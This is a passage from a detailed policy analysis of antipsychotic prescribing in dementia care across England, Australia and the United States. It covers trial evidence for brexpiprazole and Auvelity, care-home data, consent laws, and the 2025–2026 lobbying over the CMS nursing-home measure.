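The decline also began before the target. Stocks, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2017), in *Antipsychotic Prescribing to Patients Diagnosed with Dementia Without a Diagnosis of Psychosis*, examined the records of 111,346 patients across the United Kingdom. The share with repeat antipsychotic prescriptions over at least three months fell from 15.8 percent in 2001 to 8.2 percent in 2014. Most of the sustained fall came after 2007, and it did not clearly speed up after the events of 2009.

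*Antipsychotic prescribing in care homes* (Szczepura, Wild and colleagues, 2016) found almost no fall in prescribing in care homes, where the drugs were most common. The study used data from an electronic system for managing residents' medicines. In the 166 homes that had the system from the start of 2009 to the end of 2012, the share of residents on an antipsychotic went from 18.3 to 18.0 percent. The share of risperidone prescriptions that ran for 12 weeks or more rose from 70 to 84 percent, although British regulators had approved the drug for only up to six weeks in dementia.

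Szczepura and colleagues also found that residents of homes served by a single doctors' practice were less likely to be in the heaviest-prescribing group. Some homes dealt with up to 21 practices, which must have made it hard for anyone to take charge of reducing the drugs.

Care homes may have cut prescribing earlier, after British regulators warned about strokes in 2004. The 18 percent rate is well below the 48 percent in the earlier study of 12 homes, though that study counted only residents with dementia. The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, noted that the care home findings contradicted earlier results and called for a new audit, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Antipsychotic use in care homes persists despite government drive*.

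In December 2017 the NHS began to publish regular national figures on antipsychotic prescribing for people with dementia. In the first release, 9.4 percent of people diagnosed with dementia had received an antipsychotic in the previous six weeks, according to Alzheimer's Society's *NHS Digital has published dementia and antipsychotic drug prescription data* (2018). Treatment still tends to last longer than the one to three months that official guidance recommends. Pulse's *Antipsychotics prescribing in dementia often goes against dose and duration advice* describes a study of nearly 10,000 patients between 2000 and 2023, in which half of first courses lasted more than seven months.

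### The rise during the pandemic

When researchers recruited homes for the online version of WHELD in 2021, 32 percent of participating residents were on an antipsychotic, compared with 18 percent in the larger WHELD trial a few years earlier. McDermid and colleagues reported this as a significant rise since the pandemic began.

The two samples are only roughly comparable. The entry rules were similar, but the homes were different, and the later residents were three years younger on average and had slightly milder dementia. The increase was uneven across homes. The typical rate was 59 percent in the third of homes with the heaviest use, 20 percent in the middle third and 7 percent in the lowest third. Before the pandemic, only two homes were above 33 percent.

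National records show a much smaller change. Macdonald, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on antipsychotic prescribing in individuals with autism*, analyzed data from 99 percent of English practices and found that prescribing to care home residents rose by about a twelfth between early 2019 and late 2021. *Psychotropic prescribing for English care home residents with dementia* provides another check, covering 86 homes from 2014 to 2016. The table lists these figures.

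| Period | Residents counted | On an antipsychotic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | All residents of 211 homes | 18.0% | Szczepura and colleagues |
| December 2012 | All residents of 616 homes | 19.0% | Szczepura and colleagues |
| 2014 to 2016 | 1,425 with dementia in 86 homes | 17.3% | *Psychotropic prescribing for English care home residents with dementia* |
| Before the pandemic | Those with dementia in 69 homes | 18% | McDermid and colleagues |
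| Early 2019 | Care home residents nationally | 15.5% | Macdonald and colleagues |
| Late 2021 | Care home residents nationally | 16.7% | Macdonald and colleagues |
| April 2021 to January 2022 | 666 with dementia in 149 homes | 32% | McDermid and colleagues |

The national figures are lower because they include residents without dementia, but they should still have risen sharply if use among residents with dementia had nearly doubled. The most likely explanation is that the later trial attracted unusual homes, perhaps ones that wanted help with difficult behavior. English homes overall probably increased their use only modestly.

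Isolation may explain part of that increase. Lockdowns kept families away, and most medical reviews took place remotely, so fewer outsiders could notice that a resident was distressed or oversedated. Yet McDermid and colleagues found that agitation was no more common than before the pandemic. Either isolation did not make residents much more agitated, or the extra drugs hid the effect. Short staffing does not clearly explain the increase either, since staff absences and temporary shifts did not differ significantly between the heaviest- and lightest-prescribing homes.

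Some of the new prescriptions were for dying people. In April 2020 doctors started about 12 in every 1,000 care home residents on an antipsychotic, twice as many as in January. The peak was much smaller when Macdonald and colleagues excluded people who died within two weeks or who also received midazolam, a sedative doctors often use at the end of life. Many of these prescriptions were probably good care, but they don't explain why the overall rate was still higher at the end of 2021.

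### Australia's inquiry and its law on consent

Australia set up a royal commission, its highest form of public inquiry, on aged care in October 2018. In its 2019 interim report, the commission called for urgent action on the overuse of chemical restraint. It published its final report in 2021. According to *Trends in Falls and Medicine Use in Australian Long‐Term Care, 2014–2022*, the commission found serious failings in care and a limited ability to monitor quality.

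The Australian government limited its subsidy for risperidone before the commission had finished. Since January 2020, it has subsidized only one course of up to 12 weeks in 12 months for behavioral symptoms of Alzheimer's disease.

In July 2021, Australia brought in a law on restrictive practices that covers drugs a home uses mainly to influence a resident's behavior. The home may use one only as a last resort to prevent harm to the resident or someone else, and must first try other approaches where possible. It must use the least restrictive option for the shortest time and record its reasoning in a behavior support plan. A doctor or nurse practitioner must assess the resident, and she or, if she can't, a substitute decision-maker must give informed consent. Some of these conditions are relaxed in emergencies. The Aged Care Act 2024 replaced the older legislation in November 2025 but kept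 the same basic requirements.

American residents also have the right to be informed about a drug and to refuse it. The Australian law is stricter because the home needs somebody's active agreement. But consent protects a resident only if the person giving it knows what the drug does. Banerjee quotes an English carer who was told that her relative's antipsychotic was "to take the edge off the Alzheimer's," and someone who hears only that would probably agree to it.

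### Medicines and falls in 27 Australian homes

The 2026 Australian study followed 8,298 residents of 27 homes in New South Wales, all run by one nonprofit, from July 2014 to June 2022. Antipsychotic use fell by an average of 2.1 percent a quarter, which compounds to about half over the eight years. Use of drugs for anxiety and sleep fell by about 40 percent.

The fall in antipsychotic use among all residents began in early 2019, shortly after the government set up the commission, and ended in the third quarter of 2021. The consent law took effect in July 2021, and Australia began requiring homes to report falls and antipsychotic use for publication that same month, so neither change can have caused most of the decline. Publicity from the commission is a more plausible cause, and the limit on risperidone may have helped, but the researchers had no comparison group and could not separate the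 effects of overlapping reforms.

It is unclear how much residents with dementia shared in the decline. The paper's results section reports a steeper fall among them, but its discussion reports a steeper fall among residents without dementia. A larger study the paper cites, of 428 Australian homes from 2018 to 2022, found declines of about a third in both groups.

The share of residents who fell in any quarter stayed at about 30 percent as drug use declined. Falls that staff thought needed hospital attention became about 1 percent more common each quarter. Residents may have been getting frailer, or staff may have become more cautious. The researchers could not check whether these residents actually went to hospital. Banerjee had found no increase in falls in the drug trials, so the lack of improvement does not show that reducing the drugs was pointless. A more alert resident may also walk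 more and have more chances to fall. The study did not measure distress or quality of life, so it can't show whether residents felt better.

### Targets, consent and published rates

England had a national target but did not publish rates for individual care homes, and antipsychotic prescribing in those homes barely changed between 2009 and 2012. In the United States, where CMS published each home's rate and inspectors monitored it, the national rate fell by about 40 percent. This is some evidence that a target works better when it applies to individual homes, but English homes also had less room to improve. Around the start of 2019, about 15 percent of residents in both countries were on an antipsychotic, although the American figure excludes people with schizophrenia.

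England still publishes its figures by doctors' practice and area, according to NHS England's *Primary Care Dementia Data*, so families can't use them to compare care homes. Publishing them this way does make cheating less worthwhile. NICE, the agency that writes treatment guidelines for the NHS, allows no exclusions from the measure in its *Dementia*, so a false diagnosis of schizophrenia would not improve the score. Stocks and colleagues checked whether changes in recorded psychosis could explain the decline in prescribing, and found nearly the same trend when they included patients with that diagnosis. This makes false diagnoses an unlikely explanation for the English trend, although the researchers did not search patients' charts for them.

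The possibility that diagnoses are recorded for convenience remains largely untested in Australia. The researchers left out residents whose records listed a psychotic illness or Huntington's disease when they arrived, and could not verify those diagnoses. But using diagnoses from admission does prevent a home from improving its figures by adding one later. Under the consent law, treating a diagnosed mental disorder does not count as chemical restraint, so a doctor could avoid the consent rules for restraint by recording a convenient diagnosis. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens.

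After a British warning in 2004 named risperidone and olanzapine, doctors switched to other antipsychotics. From a year before the warning to about a year after it, the share of people with dementia using risperidone each month fell from 8.9 to 1.9 percent, while the share using quetiapine rose from 0.9 to 5.2 percent. Total antipsychotic use fell only from 17.6 to 15.8 percent.

Medical Xpress' *Use of anti-psychotic drugs by people with dementia 'under reported'* (2012) reports that University of East Anglia researchers also criticized the English audit for leaving out lorazepam, a sedative similar to Valium that doctors sometimes use instead of antipsychotics. The evidence on antidepressants conflicts. Pulse reported that one study of doctors' records found their use in dementia rose from 11 percent in 1995 to 26 percent in 2011, while the audit found a decline after 2006.

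The Australian researchers concluded that homes had not replaced antipsychotics with other high-risk drugs, but their figures leave this uncertain. Although antipsychotic use roughly halved, the share of residents with a high total sedative load fell by only about 5 percent over the eight years. Most of these residents may have been on several sedatives, so stopping one made little difference. Homes may also have substituted other drugs. The researchers did not examine antidepressants or opioids separately, and antidepressant use in Australian homes has been rising.

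## New drug approvals and the push to relax American rules

While England and Australia were still looking for ways to reduce antipsychotic use, a coalition of American doctors, pharmacists and nursing home groups was asking its government to relax its rules on the drugs. The coalition's case became stronger in May 2023, when the antipsychotic brexpiprazole became the first drug the FDA had approved for agitation in dementia due to Alzheimer's disease.

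### What the brexpiprazole trials found

Otsuka and Lundbeck, which sell brexpiprazole as Rexulti, tested it for agitation in three 12-week trials. Researchers in each trial randomly assigned people with Alzheimer's disease to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor the people rating them knew who was getting the drug. The main measure was the total score on the Cohen-Mansfield inventory, which runs from 29 to 203. Grossberg and colleagues published the first two trials in 2020, and Lee and colleagues published the third in JAMA Neurology in 2023.

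| Trial | Patients | Daily dose | Advantage over placebo | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 433 | 2 mg | 3.8 points | 0.2 to 7.4 |
| First | (same trial) | 1 mg | None (0.2 points worse) | 3.9 worse to 3.4 better |
| Second | 270 | 0.5 to 2 mg, adjusted by the doctor | 2.3 points | 0.8 worse to 5.5 better |
| Third | 345 | 2 or 3 mg | 5.3 points | 1.9 to 8.8 |

Patients in the third trial started at about 80 points, well above the usual threshold of 45 for clinically significant agitation. After 12 weeks, scores had fallen by 22.6 points on brexpiprazole and 17.3 on placebo, so the placebo group improved about three quarters as much as the drug group. The average patient in both groups was still quite agitated, at about 58 points on brexpiprazole and 62 on placebo.

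For one resident, 5 points could mean that she used to scream several times an hour and now screams less than once a week, with no other change. That would transform her life and her neighbors' lives. It could also mean that five behaviors each became slightly less frequent, so that she hits someone several times a week instead of once or twice a day, and paces, swears, grabs and calls out a little less, which an aide might not notice. The average doesn't show how many patients had each kind of change, or none.

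Lee and colleagues' result amounts to an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen patient on brexpiprazole would do better than one on placebo about 60 times in 100. This effect is somewhat larger than the 0.21 that the Cochrane reviewers found for newer antipsychotics, but it comes from the most favorable of the three trials. None of the trials compared brexpiprazole with risperidone.

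The label for this use does not list sleepiness among the most common side effects, so sedation probably explains less of the improvement than it did with olanzapine or quetiapine in CATIE-AD. The other main rating, a clinician's judgment of how severe the agitation was, also favored brexpiprazole in the third trial. But both ratings measure behavior, which can improve even if the patient feels no better.

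Six of the 655 patients on brexpiprazole in the three trials died, compared with one of the 388 on placebo. The investigators did not attribute any of the deaths to the drug. If the drug had no effect on survival, at least six of the seven deaths would fall in the larger drug group by chance about one time in five. The trials by themselves are therefore weak evidence of harm, and even weaker evidence of safety, because the imbalance is in the direction expected from the FDA's earlier analysis of 17 trials.

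The FDA kept the boxed warning on brexpiprazole's label about deaths in elderly people with dementia. The agency's outside advisers had voted 9 to 1 that the companies had identified patients for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had urged the FDA to refuse approval.

The approval covers agitation in Alzheimer's disease, not other kinds of dementia. Under its label, brexpiprazole is not for as-needed use, so a nurse can't properly give it to a man just because he is shouting tonight. But Otsuka and Lundbeck can now lawfully promote an antipsychotic for agitation in dementia, which Lilly and Janssen were never allowed to do.

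### A drug that is not an antipsychotic

Axsome Therapeutics has sought approval for a different approach. Its tablet, Auvelity, combines dextromethorphan, a cough suppressant that also acts on the brain, with bupropion, an antidepressant that slows the body's breakdown of dextromethorphan. The FDA approved Auvelity for depression in 2022.

The evidence that Axsome's combination reduces agitation is mixed. In a five-week trial with 366 patients, scores on the Cohen-Mansfield inventory fell by 15.4 points on the combination and 11.5 on placebo. In a second five-week trial, with 408 patients, scores fell by 13.8 points on the combination and 12.6 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

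The combination did better in two trials that, like the Devanand trial of risperidone, took patients who had improved on the drug and switched some of them to placebo. In the first, 7.5 percent of those who stayed on the combination relapsed, compared with 25.9 percent of those who switched. In the second, 8.4 and 28.6 percent relapsed. These results suggest that some patients benefit. They are a weaker guide to how a new patient will do, because the trials left out people who had not improved, and more than 70 percent of those who switched to placebo did not relapse.

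The FDA gave Axsome's application a priority review and set April 30, 2026, as its target date for a decision. Using the drug would not count toward a home's published rate of antipsychotic use, because neither ingredient is an antipsychotic. A home under pressure to lower its rate would therefore have a reason to prefer the combination to brexpiprazole, just as homes have had a reason to prefer valproate. Unlike valproate, the combination has some evidence to support its use.

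### The case against the measure

Project PAUSE (Psychoactive Appropriate Use for Safety and Effectiveness) is the coalition that wants looser rules. Its leaders are the heads of the Alliance for Aging Research, an advocacy group, and the American Society of Consultant Pharmacists. In April 2025, the coalition wrote to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, asking them to remove the antipsychotic measure from the star rating (Project PAUSE, 2025). Twenty organizations signed the letter, including societies of geriatric psychiatrists and psychiatric pharmacists, groups for family caregivers, and LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit homes.

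Their main complaint is that CMS counts nearly every antipsychotic prescription against the home, whether or not the resident needs it. Even brexpiprazole prescribed for its approved use counts, because Alzheimer's disease is not one of the diagnoses CMS excludes. If a woman who took the drug successfully at home becomes a long-stay resident, her prescription hurts the nursing home's score. Homes that specialize in severe behavioral symptoms tend to look worse than nearby homes, although they may be giving better care.

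The coalition describes a veteran with Alzheimer's disease who became aggressive. A geriatric psychiatrist prescribed an antipsychotic, and the man returned to his "usual jovial and congenial self." After two stable weeks, the home told his family that it had to reduce and eventually stop the drug. His symptoms returned, and the home restarted the drug only after he pushed a young visitor.

That was bad care, and the account is quite believable, since patients in the Devanand trial also relapsed when they stopped a drug that had helped them. But the federal rules require a home to try twice to reduce the dose in the first year, in separate quarters and at least a month apart, unless that would be clinically inappropriate. They do not require it to take a resident off an antipsychotic after two weeks. The home either misunderstood the rules or cared more about its numbers. The case supports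 the coalition's claim that pressure can lead homes to withdraw drugs carelessly, but it doesn't show that the rules require this.

Amy Stewart, a long-term care nurse quoted in the same letter, wrote that gradual dose reductions led to several hospital stays for her father, who had Alzheimer's disease. Her family had to move him to another home.

Alex Threlfall, a geriatric psychiatrist who has worked on the campaign for years, calls the measure "discriminatory" in *Partnering to Protect Mental Health Care in Nursing Homes* (2025). He objects that it discourages treatment for nursing home residents who are stable on an antipsychotic. But there is a good reason to treat nursing homes differently. Aides and managers benefit when a resident is sedated, and she usually can't leave or find another doctor. A daughter looking after her mother at home may also be tempted to sedate her for convenience,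 but she doesn't have 40 other people to care for that night.

### How well the argument holds up

Agitation often is suffering, as the campaign's supporters say. *Assessing the Impact of the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*, a paper by the law and consulting firm Manatt, lists problems that accompany behavioral and psychiatric symptoms in dementia, including worse quality of life, faster decline and earlier death. But this doesn't show that antipsychotics would prevent those problems. CATIE-AD detected no gain in quality of life from the drugs, and they raise the risk of death. Manatt also includes apathy among the symptoms, which a sedating drug is more likely to worsen than relieve.

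There is some evidence that homes turn people away, but it is limited. It includes the account of the doctor who told Crystal and colleagues that his director of nursing avoided new residents on antipsychotics. Project PAUSE also cites a federal study of discharges from 2012 to 2017, in which behavioral symptoms and psychiatric disorders were the most prominent risk factors for a resident leaving a home alive. The coalition admits that nobody knows how many of these residents a home could have kept if it had felt freer to prescribe. Homes have always had reasons to discharge residents who hit others. The study began after the federal campaign did, so it can't show whether such discharges became more common.

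Under-treatment is also hard to measure. Harnisch and colleagues' trial of warning letters to doctors detected no rise in agitation, but few nursing home residents came off the drug. Cases like the veteran's could be fairly common among the most severely affected residents without changing an average.

CMS has overstated its case too. In October 2024 Evan Shulman, who directed the agency's nursing home division, said that "a preponderance of evidence" suggested residents had a better quality of life and faced fewer health risks off the drugs. There is strong evidence for the fewer health risks but not for the better quality of life, and the first WHELD trial gave some reason to worry about residents who are taken off a drug and get nothing in its place.

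Project PAUSE's legal argument is weaker. It cites section 1801 of the Medicare law, which forbids federal officials to control the practice of medicine, and a 1975 case about federal rules on hospital admissions. But the court in that case said only that the rules would amount to control if they in fact determined doctors' decisions. A star rating does not stop a doctor from prescribing or Medicare from paying for the drug. Inspectors can penalize a home for unjustified prescribing, which is closer to control, but in 1987 Congress itself gave residents the right to be free from chemical restraint.

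The coalition also says that the measure has an "outsized" effect on a home's stars. Its example is a home that dropped to one star for quality after failing an audit of its schizophrenia diagnoses. That drop is the penalty for inaccurate diagnoses, and a home with the same number of residents on antipsychotics but accurate records would not receive it.

The complaints about brexpiprazole, even if they are all right, justify only an exception for approved uses. Dropping the measure would also remove the pressure on homes that use quetiapine to make residents easier to shower, although Project PAUSE says it does not want to encourage off-label prescribing.

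### Who is behind the campaign

Drug makers have helped fund the groups lobbying CMS. The Washington Post reported on March 6, 2026, that the government was reconsidering its policy after "a sustained lobbying campaign by groups backed by the manufacturers of antipsychotics" (quoted in Becker's Behavioral Health, *Trump administration weighs looser policies on nursing home antipsychotic use*). LeadingAge (2026) replied that many of the "industry" responses in the Post's article actually came from Project PAUSE, a coalition to which it belongs. Project PAUSE's 2025 letter does not disclose the coalition's funders. The Alliance for Aging Research, whose chief executive co-chairs Project PAUSE, paid for Manatt's paper.

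Money from drug companies doesn't make the argument wrong, and psychiatrists who treat violent, terrified patients have their own reasons to make it. But the companies would gain from a looser measure, and so would other members of Project PAUSE, including LeadingAge, whose homes receive the star ratings. The consultant pharmacists could gain too, because Project PAUSE wants a pharmacist and a doctor to document independently why a home has not tried to lower a resident's dose.

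The Long Term Care Community Coalition, which speaks for residents, thinks the government has been too lenient. In its *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2026), the coalition calls most of the reported progress since 2012 "illusory" and attributes it to false diagnoses, exclusions and changes in what doctors prescribe. It cites an estimate that at least 21 percent of residents were on an antipsychotic in 2021, far above the published rate. That gap is a poor measure of concealment because the higher figure includes people who really have schizophrenia. Calling most of the progress illusory also goes too far, because pharmacy claims show a substantial fall too.

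LTCCC's account of the cause is better supported. It says that understaffed homes use drugs to manage behavior that calls for time and training. If so, a looser measure would make it easier to medicate agitated residents just after CMS repealed the rule that would have required more aides.

Both sides want better information about residents, at least in principle. In its letter to MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, Project PAUSE welcomed the view of the commission's staff and members that the star ratings lack any measure of patients' experience. It added that families' experience of Alzheimer's disease is essential to judging care. A rating based partly on whether residents seemed comfortable would answer some of the coalition's complaints and expose a home that kept its residents sedated.

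### What CMS was considering

CMS said its review was meant to support the use of antipsychotics where a resident's condition calls for them, and that it would still discourage inappropriate prescribing, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Two weeks after the Post's first article, Rowland (2026) reported in *Nursing homes falsely label patients schizophrenic to sedate them* that the agency was considering whether homes could stop reporting antipsychotic use that they could show was appropriate. He wrote that the pressure came from Congress as well as industry groups. His article also covered HHS OIG's two reports on misuse and false diagnoses, which came out while CMS was weighing the change.

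Those reports are a good reason to doubt the idea. Suppose two homes each have 100 long-stay residents, 20 of them on antipsychotics. The first takes eight residents off the drugs, and its rate falls to 12 percent. The second changes no prescriptions but files paperwork showing that 15 of the 20 prescriptions are appropriate. If CMS stopped counting those 15, the second home's rate would fall to about 5 percent, and it would look better than the first.

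The second home's paperwork might be honest, but signatures from a doctor and a pharmacist would not be much protection. Inspectors found doctors who diagnosed schizophrenia without seeing the patient and pharmacists who approved drugs month after month without comment. "Agitation" would also be far easier to claim than schizophrenia, because it is common in dementia and the home's own staff record it.

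Manatt suggests other options, including more exclusion diagnoses, a second measure alongside the first, or an evidence-based benchmark for how much antipsychotic use to expect. CMS could also keep publishing each home's rate with an explanation but leave it out of the star rating. This would reduce the penalty for treating a resident who needs the drug, and families could still ask why a home's rate was 40 percent. It would also weaken a home's incentive to cut needless use, although the 2015 change to the star rating seems to have had only a small effect.

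### The rules in December 2026

CMS does not appear to have adopted the exemption. In January 2026 it began using the stricter version of the measure, which uses claims data, and it was still planning corrections to it for late October. Residents on brexpiprazole for Alzheimer's agitation therefore still count against their nursing homes.

Project PAUSE has had more success in Congress. LeadingAge reports that the coalition got language into the reports accompanying the 2026 spending bills. The language directs the FDA to re-evaluate boxed warnings, and directs the health department and CMS to revise the measure so that it better separates appropriate from inappropriate prescribing. Lawmakers use such language to tell agencies what they want done, but it doesn't have the force of law. The boxed warning on antipsychotics was still in place when Becker's Behavioral Health described it in March.

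The federal limit on as-needed orders has survived an earlier attempt to loosen it. These orders let staff decide when a resident gets a drug, so they are probably the easiest kind to use for convenience. As-needed orders for psychotropic drugs are limited to 14 days. A doctor can extend most of these orders by recording a reason, but must evaluate the resident in person before renewing one for an antipsychotic. In 2019 CMS proposed letting doctors extend antipsychotic orders in the same way as the others. Chad Worz, who now co-chairs Project PAUSE, told McKnight's that prescribers rarely use as-needed orders except to find the right dose or treat an acute psychotic episode, but he welcomed a more uniform rule. The guidance for inspectors still included the 14-day limit in 2025, when Project PAUSE listed it among the details it considered excessive.

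The latest chance to change these rules came on November 5, 2026, when CMS proposed to cut requirements for all 21 types of health care provider it regulates. Nursing homes would save the most, an estimated $142.6 million of the total savings of about $320 million a year, according to the investment newsletter *CMS Wants to Stop Making Nursing Home Buyers Tear Out Old Rooms* (Gayed, 2026). The changes it lists for nursing homes concern COVID-19 vaccination, reports of respiratory illness, notices to the state ombudsman, room sizes and bathrooms, and reports on workers' pay. None concerns antipsychotics or as-needed orders.

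CMS also asked for opinions on letting nurse practitioners and physician assistants make some of the nursing home visits now required of doctors. This could increase or reduce prescribing. A nurse practitioner who is in the building every week may notice that a resident is oversedated, but inspectors found one who added schizophrenia to dozens of records in a day. The public can comment on the proposal until January 11, 2027, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Rural Long-Term Care Facilities*.

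Other parts of the government are moving in the opposite direction. In 2026, LeadingAge Ohio told its members about a federal health department initiative on psychotropic drugs. The department had focused mainly on children and adolescents, but LeadingAge Ohio advised nursing homes to keep paying attention to informed consent, documentation and dose reductions.

The antipsychotic measure is not part of the regulations that CMS proposed to revise in November. However, Project PAUSE believes that the agency could still drop it from the star rating with a memo to state inspectors, without a formal rule or a public comment period.
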